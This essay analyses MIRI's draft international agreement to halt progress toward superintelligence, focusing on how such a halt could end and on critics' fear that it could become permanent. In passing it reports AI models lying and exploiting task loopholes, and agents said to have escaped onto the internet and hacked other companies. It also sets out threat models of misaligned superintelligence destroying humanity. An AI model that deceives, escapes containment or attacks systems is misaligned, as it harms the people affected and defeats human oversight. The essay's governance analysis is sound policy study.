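# Exit conditions for ending a global superintelligence halt

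## What a superintelligence halt is and the ways it could end

A superintelligence halt is a global, enforced stop to AI training and research that advances toward artificial superintelligence, while people keep using existing AI. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built ASI, though many of the leading AI companies intend to. In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, published a detailed plan for a halt. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets out an example treaty article by article. Work on such treaties has focused mostly on the restrictions and very little on how they would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier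 AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that some people see this gap as an obstacle to reaching any agreement.

MIRI wants a halt because of alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Developers build a modern AI with an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights until the system performs well. Nobody can then set a goal in those weights by hand, or say with confidence how the system will act in situations unlike its training. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) argues that an ASI built this way would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that the expected result is human extinction. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction, roughly what many experts give, is reason enough to stop. Developers might not get a second attempt with an ASI,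 and Scher and colleagues add that much easier problems remain unsolved: users can still trick models into forbidden outputs, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie.

On this view, the halt has to be global because a partial one would gain so little time. Scher and colleagues want the option of halting for decades, but they estimate that the United States pausing alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-China pause without wider enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

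A halt is easily confused with an "off switch" or a short pause. MIRI's *Summary* of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes the off switch as the technical and legal infrastructure that would let governments stop AI development if they chose to. A halt is the decision to use it. A government could support building the switch without yet having a view on whether to use it. MIRI also distinguishes a short pause, perhaps after an AI disaster, from the long moratorium it thinks is necessary.

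### What the draft agreement covers

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, so they limit the computation used in training instead. Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a limit called the Strict Threshold. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the training run in advance, open its code and data to review, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without permission. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of models older than the agreement. The weights of many such models are already public, so governments could not stop people from running them but might stop people from substantially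 improving them.

The draft uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its yardstick. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24, so the ceiling would have ruled it out. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025. Any cluster larger than sixteen H100s would have to be housed in a monitored facility. States could respond to violations with sanctions or, as a last resort, with cyber or military strikes on the facilities involved.

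The draft limits research as well as training, because developers could use better algorithms to build dangerous systems within the permitted amounts of computation. It restricts work on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on training spread across many unmonitored sites, and on faster AI chips and ways of making them. It permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. Regulators could also authorise training above the computation ceiling for applications such as self-driving cars.

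People could also keep using the chatbots and other models they already have, on monitored chips. The draft permits this because, as of August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that running existing models could obviously do much to bring ASI closer. Inspectors therefore mainly had to distinguish running models from training them. Scher and colleagues also warned that a model able to automate a substantial part of AI development would need controls on its use too. Their judgement about existing models quickly became outdated. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and, in July 2026, hacked other companies. A version of the draft written now would probably have to be stricter about running models.

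### Five ways a halt could end

Finke observes that states leave an agreement either when it has achieved its purpose or when it has not but a state wants to leave anyway. A well-made treaty should make the first case more likely. The two cases cover at least five distinct exit mechanisms, and two sides arguing about "the exit" can misunderstand each other because they have different mechanisms in mind.

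MIRI hopes for certification, in which a body with the authority to decide finds that the conditions for safe development now hold and lifts the restrictions. A small example comes from molecular biology. In the 1970s, scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because of possible hazards. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, describes how the 1975 Asilomar conference then produced rules under which the research could go on. Some especially dangerous experiments stayed off limits. But the guidelines were voluntary, and scientists were largely judging their own field, so the case is a weak guide to what rival governments would do. Treaties offer even less of a model. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental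 agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none that set specific criteria for ending the whole agreement once they were met. Their exit terms mostly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave.

A halt could expire on a set date without any finding about whether superintelligence is still dangerous. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it shortly before the first term ran out. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired, which required no finding that nuclear weapons had become safer.

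A halt could also end gradually. If it caps computation, the cap could rise from 10^24 to 10^25 when some condition holds, and later rise again, until it no longer restrains anyone. Finke calls a condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition, and one for ending the agreement permanently a termination condition. The United States loosened nuclear secrecy in a similar way. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted practically all information about atomic weapons and the production of nuclear material. In 1954 Congress changed the law to allow a civilian nuclear industry, which meant sharing some of that information with private companies while keeping the rest secret.

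A halt could also end because a country withdraws, which can lead the whole agreement to collapse. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987 for an unlimited duration. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the treaty's terms. The MIRI draft also has an unlimited duration and a right of withdrawal, so its unlimited duration is not a prediction that it will last. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the risk that a covert project builds ASI despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building ASI first.

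Technical change, unlike the other ways a halt could end, can end it without anyone deciding to. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22, the size anyone may train unmonitored, in a little over four years. Regulators could lower the thresholds in response, but eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to train dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. A single invention can also reduce the necessary computation faster than the trend. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress. The research limits are meant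 to slow these advances. If they failed, the treaty could remain legally in force but no longer effectively prevent anything.

### Dates and conditions

Two public appeals, both organised by FLI, show the difference between ending a halt by the calendar and ending it by a test.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on AI laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for "at least 6 months". More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, including MIRI's Nate Soares. The letter proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly.

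The six months were a minimum. In FAQs published nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) conceded that the measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The letter does contain something like a test, which is that developers should build powerful AI systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. But the letter did not tie the end of the pause to that test. The end date was easy for everyone to recognize, and FLI published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) when it came, but no pause had taken place.

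Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the plan also has "strong public buy-in". It sets no end date. According to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, the signatories include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. The Statement is only a sentence long and doesn't specify how the prohibition would work. In the 2026 conference version of the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues present their agreement as what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

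Public buy-in is a separate condition from safety, so the prohibition would still stand if the public refused, even if all scientists agreed that ASI was safe to build. Read strictly, "not lifted before" makes both conditions necessary but not sufficient, so the Statement does not oblige anyone to lift the prohibition once they are met. It also does not specify who would judge whether either condition is met.

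Finke describes the trade-off between the two approaches in terms of accuracy and verifiability. A fixed time limit scores high on verifiability, since anyone can check the date, but low on accuracy, since the danger may not have diminished by then. Conditions based on progress in safety research and in society's preparations score high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. Some proposals combine a fixed term with a later decision about conditions.

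### Exit conditions and exit routes

An exit condition is a state of affairs that would justify lifting the halt, in whole or in part. An exit route is a programme of work meant to bring that state about. People often confuse the two when they debate a halt. For example, someone asked when a halt would end might naturally reply that the world would spend the time on alignment research, which is a route. That research might succeed in five years or fail for fifty, and the reply doesn't include a way to tell whether it has succeeded.

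The same goes for human intelligence augmentation, which means raising human cognitive ability by biological or other technical means. Smarter researchers might solve alignment sooner, but having them would not show that it had been solved.

FLI's 2023 letter sets out a programme of work and a date, but only a loose general standard for what the work must achieve. The 2025 Statement, also from FLI, has two conditions and no programme for reaching them. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions, including an established consensus that methods for aligning ASI work, and also sketch a stage of their plan, "Solving for ASI", in which the world directs effort toward the unsolved problems.

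One possible condition on their list, the creation of a single, globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution, doesn't fit neatly into any one category. People could verify that such a project had been set up, so its creation can serve as a condition. But Finke points out that it would reduce the danger only indirectly, by letting its members put adequate resources into safety once they no longer had to race each other. The people running it would still need their own condition for deciding when it was safe to go further.

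## MIRI's position: halt until the dangers are solved

The global project is the last of four conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt. They intend the agreement to last until the circumstances of AI development "are no longer catastrophically dangerous", and they write that the conditions for lifting its restrictions "may include":

- a strong alignment research field that has spent years successfully solving alignment-related problems
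- an established consensus that methods for aligning ASI work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation, meaning the spread of dangerous AI to people who would use it recklessly or maliciously
- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution

The list is one sentence in a report of more than fifty pages. It is in the explanation of the plan, so a government that signed the treaty text would not be agreeing to it. In Article I of the treaty, states promise not to develop or deploy ASI "by any means", with no mention of when this might change. The closest wording to such a mention is in the preamble, where states affirm the need to prevent ASI "under present conditions".

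Article II defines ASI as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An aligned ASI would presumably still have that ability, even if it never used it. Article I would therefore still forbid it after all four conditions were met, and governments would have to amend the treaty before anyone could build it.

The words "may include" leave open whether all four conditions are necessary and whether together they would be enough. Finke calls the global project one of the necessary conditions, which is firmer than MIRI's own wording. Scher and colleagues published a newer version of their report in conference proceedings in July 2026, with the same four conditions in the same words.

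### What the conditions require

The first two conditions concern alignment, but the field could meet one without the other. Researchers might build a good record on today's problems, such as stopping models from lying to users, and still disagree about whether the same methods would work on a system much smarter than humans. Or they might agree on a promising theory before anyone had used it for long. Because the first condition requires years of success, even a breakthrough in the first month of the halt would not end it quickly. Scher and colleagues do not specify how many years, which problems count, or whose agreement would make a consensus. It is also disputed whether anyone could reliably test for success.

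Controls on misuse would matter even if researchers had solved alignment, because an AI system that reliably does what its user wants would also help a user who wants a biological weapon. Finke suggests that governments could judge these controls by how well they prevent harm from existing AI. One database lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, with 211 attributed to malicious actors. But Finke doubts that governments could learn much from a low count during the halt about the more powerful systems built after it. People who wanted the halt to continue could also cause incidents on purpose.

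The global project might be the hardest condition to meet. Finke thinks it would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation between states, and that a successful project could become powerful compared with any one of them, so governments might not want to create it. If the agreement also required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the halt by staying out. Finke assumes that the old restrictions would still bind everyone outside the project, in which case meeting the condition would end the halt for only one developer.

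Scher and colleagues add that world leaders might want to require progress on other problems: unemployment, concentration of power, geopolitical instability and misuse (which is on both lists). These requirements are optional, but they could prolong the halt after alignment is solved. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, the team expects leaders to want years to understand and deal with the rest. The team also hopes to attract governments that don't share MIRI's fear of misaligned AI. A government that joined because it feared mass unemployment would have little reason to lift the halt just because researchers had solved alignment.

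MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, mainly because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but they don't want to rely on it being enough. Governments that prepare for a long halt can still end it early if they later decide that a shorter one is acceptable.

AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. OpenAI set up a team for this, which it later disbanded, and Anthropic has made it a key focus. Scher and colleagues concede that the approach might work if companies were much more cautious than they are. But they think that early systems might not solve the hard problems quickly, and that more capable systems would be more dangerous to create. The approach also requires an aligned AI, or a way to get useful work out of an unaligned one,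 and they doubt that anyone could be confident of having either.

### The last two stages of the plan

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch six stages that lead from today's politics to ASI. The first three run from joint declarations and shared data to trials of inspection methods, and in the fourth the treaty takes effect. In the fifth, "Solving for ASI", the world uses the time it has gained to work on alignment, on preventing misuse and concentration of power, and on managing social, economic and geopolitical upheaval. Governments also make critical infrastructure more resilient, build systems for responding quickly to new risks, and adapt the agreement as politics and technology change.

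The sixth stage, "Safe implementation of superintelligence", has a one-line description, in which the world puts the solutions into practice and "maintains safety and coordination mechanisms". Some of the institutions would therefore continue after the halt ends. The first stage is far more specific and includes, for example, a promise by the United States and China not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks or elections.

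Neither the appendix nor the rest of the report gives a test for moving from the fifth stage to the sixth. The test's absence from the appendix alone would matter less, because Scher and colleagues call the sequence a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. MIRI's May 2026 summary follows a similar path but ends once the treaty is in force, with "breathing room" for research into the safe design of superhuman minds. It leaves out both the four conditions and the sixth stage.

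### Who could relax the restrictions

The treaty gives control over the restrictions to two bodies. The Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, sets policy. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) is an expert organisation that coordinates the monitoring of chips and training and proposes changes to the technical rules. Under Article III, the Council can adopt a change only by consensus. Each member can also veto any decision by the CTB. The Council appoints and can recall the CTB's head, the Director-General, whose four-year term it can renew once.

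Scher and colleagues deliberately made the restrictions hard to loosen, and describe the agreement as "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds or weaken provisions". They also wanted the agreement to stay flexible, which is one reason the Council starts with only two members. Other powerful states might join later, and each would bring another veto.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the computation thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that states must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This power seems designed for tightening the rules, for example after someone discovers a much more efficient way to train AI, although the text does not rule out loosening them.

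One Council member could therefore undo an emergency tightening by withholding approval. A deadlocked Council can neither tighten nor loosen the written limits. The halt could still weaken, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable systems within the same limits.

Under Article IV.4, the CTB can also authorise training above the Strict Threshold for safety tests, medical uses and anything else that the Director-General considers safe, unless a Council member vetoes the exception. The paragraph sets no upper limit on the size of these training runs, so in principle the CTB could let alignment researchers train and study a large model long before anyone lifted the general ceiling. The CTB could not authorise an ASI, because Article I would still forbid one.

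Article XIII lets the CTB require tests of any model that developers train under the agreement's rules, which gives it some of the evidence it needs to decide whether to revise the limits. Scher and colleagues mainly want the tests to detect danger, such as models becoming more capable despite the research restrictions, or someone finding a way of prompting an old model that makes it perform much better. The tests might also reveal unexpected behaviour, which would be useful to alignment researchers. But the detailed results stay secret unless the Director-General decides that sharing them may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. This could slow the scientific consensus that the second condition requires, since many scientists would not see the data.

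For anything more fundamental, such as changing the purpose of an article, the Council must amend the treaty under Article XIV. An amendment takes effect when all Council members agree to it. Other states can recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them, and those states cannot vote on the amendments it proposes. Every three years the Council must invite all member states to a conference to review whether the treaty is achieving its purposes. Scher and colleagues chose a short interval because AI changes so fast, and they think it may need to be shorter still. The conference can discuss ending the halt, but Article XIV does not give it the power to end it.

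### A proposal to raise the ceiling tenfold

Suppose that, six years into the halt, the CTB's experts come to think the Strict Threshold could safely rise from 10^24 to 10^25 operations. The new threshold would allow training runs as large as those used for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the old threshold in under three hours. It would reach the new one in a little over a day.

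The experts would first need evidence. They could test models trained below the old ceiling and study models from before the agreement, of which between 50 and 100 had already passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Neither group would show what a developer could do with 10^25 operations and the techniques available six years later. The CTB would have to estimate the abilities of models that nobody had yet trained, and the treaty limits computation because such estimates are difficult.

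If the experts were satisfied, the Director-General would propose the change to the Council. If the United States agreed and China refused, the ceiling would stay at 10^24. The draft is a little unclear about whether a change proposed by the CTB needs both members' approval or goes ahead unless one of them vetoes it, but one refusal would block it either way. In their commentary on Article XIV, Scher and colleagues treat any relaxation of the thresholds as needing consensus.

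China could block a US-backed proposal without arguing that any of the four conditions remained unmet, or giving any reason at all. It might doubt the alignment research or think that American companies would gain more from a higher ceiling. The United States could block a Chinese-backed proposal just as easily.

The United States would have nowhere to appeal. The treaty's dispute procedure covers only how states carry out the agreement, and the Council itself settles those disputes. The other member states could recommend a higher limit, and the next review conference could debate it, but China's refusal would keep the existing limit in place even if every other country supported the change.

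Even if the Council agreed to raise the ceiling, American and Chinese inspectors would still have to approve each large training run, so China could agree to the higher ceiling and then veto individual runs. The same rule would limit a Director-General who raised the ceiling as an emergency measure. Thirty days would be more than enough for a run that takes a day, but inspectors from both countries would have to let it start.

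The two governments could also agree to raise the ceiling or amend Article I even if none of the four conditions held. Finke notes that general treaty law would let the member states end the agreement at any time if they all consented. The four conditions would affect the outcome only if governments chose to apply them.

### Leaving the agreement

Withdrawing from the treaty would do little to free a country from the halt. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration and lets a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either move its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips abroad, to a place under Council-approved control, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face sanctions, sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build ASI. Scher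 and colleagues acknowledge that these demands go beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in earlier treaties.

The clause seems unlikely to work against the United States or China. Each has a veto in the Council and would presumably keep it during its year of notice, so it could refuse to approve any arrangement for its own chips. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, citing North Korea, which left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

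They also describe stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each of them permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. Manufacturers could make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Or states could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner withdrew.

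### Why MIRI wants the halt to end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares reject the idea that MIRI wants to prevent ASI permanently, though the treaty's strictness could give that impression. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that such a regime "shouldn't last forever", and also that it couldn't.

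Their practical reason is that nobody can stop AI research completely. Given enough time, researchers would probably find much more efficient ways of making AI, or a rogue group would get around the ban. Even safety research could lead to more efficient AI. By studying existing language models, researchers might eventually learn to design AI systems instead of growing them through training. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect that, long before then, a partial understanding would let people build much more efficient systems that they still could not align.

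They also think a permanent halt would be wrong. They guess that keeping humanity at its present level forever would require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". Even if it didn't, they would still think it a poor choice, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be. They support a ban because they think superintelligence is dangerous enough to require one, and they reject the idea that society must either accept the risks of AI or give up on that future.

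Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want the halt to have an "off-ramp", and the best one they can think of is to use the time to make human researchers much more intelligent. Human augmentation is not one of Scher and colleagues' four conditions, though augmented researchers could in principle help satisfy the first two by solving alignment. The book's website and the draft treaty don't make that connection.

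MIRI has wanted eventual superintelligence for longer than it has wanted a halt. Its founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was focusing on alignment. Two decades later it had lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, and in 2023 it prioritized policy and communications over research.

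At the start of 2024, MIRI said it now wanted governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood these systems drastically better, with good reason to be confident in that understanding, and could keep them away from malicious or careless people. The requirement for better understanding reappears in Scher and colleagues' conditions about alignment, and the requirement to restrict access reappears in their condition about misuse and proliferation. MIRI added that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence.

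Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gave a similar account in a May 2026 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* He wants the halt to last until people have a "radically better understanding" of how to build superintelligence safely. Learning to align an AI would not be enough, because people would still have to decide which values to give it and whom to trust with it, and stop anyone else from building a dangerous one.

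Bourgon called a treaty a stopgap that might hold back the most advanced AI for something like 10 or 20 years, but did not expect it to work for 50. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that far more efficient AI is possible, and a few clever ideas might one day let someone build a very powerful system on a handful of desktop computers. Bourgon thought it very unlikely that anyone could prevent superintelligence forever, and would not aim for that future anyway.

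The 10 or 20 years are a guess about how long the treaty could keep working. In announcing their report, Scher and colleagues guessed that it might take "decades" before AI development can proceed safely. If both guesses are right, the treaty could stop working before researchers have made it safe to proceed.

### What MIRI leaves open

MIRI has named conditions for ending the halt, but it has not said how to measure them, who would certify them, or when a decision is due. The lack of a certifier is surprising, because the draft provides for certification elsewhere. The CTB coordinates the certification of destroyed chips. The coalition can certify that a state has stopped a dangerous project, and it certifies that a withdrawing state will be unable to build dangerous AI. The CTB's seven divisions do work such as tracking chips, controlling research and reviewing models, but none is assigned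 to judge whether alignment methods work. The Director-General could create a division for this, but Article III doesn't require it.

Scher and colleagues write that the exact details of the conditions "remain open to debate". Their treaty is an illustration, and they expect the governments involved to write the real one through negotiation and expert review. They think the list of problems to solve during the halt could change as people learn more about how ASI would develop. Bourgon made the same point about the treaty as a whole. MIRI's governance team had six people, and Bourgon did not think MIRI knew how to "one-shot a treaty", or get it right on the first attempt.

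These are good reasons for treating any exit terms as provisional, but they don't fully explain why the draft has none. Scher and colleagues offer what they call best guesses for other terms, including the computation limits, a 120-day deadline for declaring large chip clusters, and a maximum of 20 surprise inspections per country each year. Existing models probably made some of these guesses easier, because researchers can see roughly what a given amount of computation produces. Nobody has aligned an ASI, so there is no comparable experience to guide the exit terms. MIRI acknowledged in early 2024 that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to proceed, and the treaty it published almost two years later gives them no method for doing so.

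## The objection: a halt with no clear test for ending it could last forever

Under MIRI's draft, two rival governments would decide when to end the halt, with no test to apply. Critics fear the halt could therefore stay in force long after the danger had passed. One of them is Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many people to the risks of ASI. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. In one, a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or governments keep extending it without ever formally making it permanent. Bostrom also points out that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they apparently want someone to build superintelligence eventually.

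The objection does not depend on MIRI secretly wanting a permanent ban. It concerns what governments would do with the treaty once they had it:

1. Whether the conditions for ending the halt have been met is a matter of judgement.
2. Ending the halt takes an agreement between governments, while continuing it takes no decision at all.
3. Officials who ended the halt too early would get the blame for a disaster, but officials who kept it too long would rarely get blamed for anything.
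4. The longer the halt lasted, the fewer people would have the skills, money or motivation to push for ending it.

Therefore the halt could continue long after people could build superintelligence safely, and perhaps forever.

The conclusion also assumes that governments could enforce a halt for that long, which is doubtful. The draft's text supports the claims about judgement and agreement, but the claims about blame and shrinking support are conjectures about how people would behave.

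### Judgement and agreement

Scher and colleagues give no way to measure their four conditions. Their draft requires a state that sabotages or bombs an illegal AI project to publish a statement of the conditions under which it will stop, and to commit to stopping once they are met, but it includes no such statement for the halt itself.

This vagueness is defensible, because officials twenty years into a halt would know far more about AI than anyone writing a treaty today. A precise test written now could turn out to be wrong, and might even oblige them to end the halt while ASI was still dangerous. But the draft leaves that judgement to the Executive Council, and either member could refuse to end the halt without giving a reason.

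Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, compares a conditional ban on superintelligence to the rules for medicines. In a debate that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball debate ban superintelligence*, he says companies must satisfy independent scientists that the benefits of a drug, car or aeroplane outweigh the harms before they can sell it, and he wants the same rule for superintelligence. On this view, the ban would lift once a developer met that standard, just as a company can sell a drug once it is approved.

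The comparison is fair as a defence of the principle, but it also shows that MIRI's draft lacks an approval procedure. A drug company can run a trial, submit the results and get a ruling. A developer with a promising design for a safe ASI would have no way to seek approval, since Article I forbids ASI outright. It also couldn't run the equivalent of a clinical trial without first building the ASI.

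Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed Tegmark in the debate, thinks problems start when people try to turn the principle into policy. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball said any practical version of the Statement on Superintelligence "would not feel nice to sign".

The need for agreement matters more because the halt would be global. In Bostrom's comparison, a company with a lead can pause on its own, but only until its rivals catch up. A government can impose a longer pause on its own country, with a greater risk that it stays in place too long. Under a tightly enforced international ban, no country could continue AI development and show the others that it was safe. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is most likely to become permanent in this case.

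Bostrom also expects a moratorium that begins as a technical decision by officials to be easier to lift than one that grows out of a mass movement against AI. This is awkward for MIRI, which hopes to win political support by persuading people that ASI would kill everyone. If it succeeded, a later government would have to persuade the same public that ASI had become safe.

### Who would get the blame

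The draft doesn't cover how officials would behave, but drug regulation suggests that the worry about blame is realistic. In 1962 President Kennedy gave an award to Frances Kelsey, the American drug reviewer who had refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in other countries. A reviewer who delays a good drug is much less likely to become famous for it, because the patients who die waiting usually don't know that the drug would have saved them.

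The CTB's Director-General would be in a similar position. The Executive Council could recall a Director-General who proposed relaxing the limits too early, so proposing nothing would probably be safer for them.

This pressure has limits. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists campaigned for faster approval of experimental drugs, and American regulators did speed up. If many people came to believe that ASI could cure their illnesses, they might campaign against the halt in the same way.

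Supporters of a halt can also reply that officials should be more afraid of ending it too early than of keeping it too long. Governments that keep the halt a year too long can end it the following year, but nobody can correct the mistake if they end it too early and ASI kills everyone. Scher and colleagues apply similar reasoning to limits on training. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, so they choose low limits because of the "massive negative effect of setting thresholds too high".

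I think this reply would justify waiting when in doubt, but officials can't use it to decide when to stop waiting, because they could repeat it every year.

Delay is also not fully reversible. Ending a halt later can't bring back the people who died during an unnecessary extra year, and a permanent halt is by definition never corrected.

Bostrom describes two ways the postponement might go on indefinitely. Governments that had set a date for launching ASI might put it off each time it arrived, like a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but balks at the edge. The delay could also continue even if everyone were perfectly consistent. If the people with influence are always fairly young and healthy, waiting a few decades is in their own interest. By the time those decades have passed, a new group of fairly young and healthy people has replaced them, with the same reason to wait. Bostrom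 thinks competition between developers would usually prevent this. He worries more about "a coordinated international body with broad discretion over timing", which describes the Executive Council well.

### Would support for ending the halt shrink?

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their draft restricts. During a long halt, most of them would find other work, and few students would train to replace them. Investors would put their money elsewhere. The halt would also create jobs for inspectors and administrators, who might not want it to end.

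But companies could still sell access to existing models and build specialised ones, and many would presumably like higher limits. Success with specialised AI in medicine might also make the public want more. The claim that support would shrink is therefore the weakest of the four.

A better reason to expect growing reluctance is that ending the halt could become more dangerous with time. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ends, giving the world little chance to adjust. Officials who foresaw the leap might keep postponing the end of the halt, which would make the leap larger. The draft restricts research on chips and algorithms, and governments could raise the limits gradually, so this would be a serious problem only if research continued despite the restrictions.

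### What the world would lose

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence could greatly speed up medicine, curing diseases and eventually reversing ageing. He compares building ASI to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The patient might die in surgery, but refusing it is also dangerous, and waiting makes sense only if the surgery is getting safer quickly enough.

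ASI might also protect humanity from other catastrophes, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that as people delay AI to work on alignment, the danger from AI falls while the accumulated danger from everything else rises. He argues that the two dangers eventually become equal, and further delay then does more harm than good. He expects this to take decades, not centuries.

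The largest loss might be the long-run future. If civilisation could spread beyond Earth and last for millions of years, most of the people who could ever live haven't been born yet. Perhaps humanity could reach that future without ASI, but it would have to survive long enough, and would probably progress much more slowly.

A permanent halt would need permanent enforcement. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says their ban would put the world on a "permanent wartime footing". Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would create some risk of authoritarianism, though they think the current race creates more.

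On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the choice between full speed and stagnation forever a "false dichotomy", because humanity could reach the same future by a slower and safer route. This is a good answer to the charge that they oppose progress, but it doesn't address the worry that governments would never take the slower route, whatever MIRI wanted.

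### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom tries to answer this with a model that counts only the interests of people alive today, who have an average of 40 years left to live. He assumes that if ASI goes well, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He also assumes that everyone dies at once if ASI goes badly.

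Suppose first that the only options are to launch ASI now or never. Launching gives people more expected years of life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the risk of catastrophe, so it does for any risk below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on how much ASI is assumed to extend people's lives through medicine. If it would add only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

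In practice, governments could also wait while safety research reduced the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best time to launch is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if ASI is launched today, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly risk of death is m₀ before ASI (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

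If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year cuts it to 45%, a gain of five percentage points. During that year, a person has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. ASI would have saved that person only half the time, so the expected loss is about 1.25 points, and waiting is worthwhile. After nine years the risk is about 19%. Waiting another year would gain only about two points and lose about two. The formula gives a best launch time of 9.4 years.

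Launching ASI at that point would give people alive today about 910 more years of life on average, compared with 700 if it were launched immediately. Waiting 40 years would reduce the risk of catastrophe to below 1%, but 63% of today's population would die in the meantime, and the average would fall to about 540 years, which is worse than launching immediately. A permanent halt would leave them with the 40 years they could already expect.

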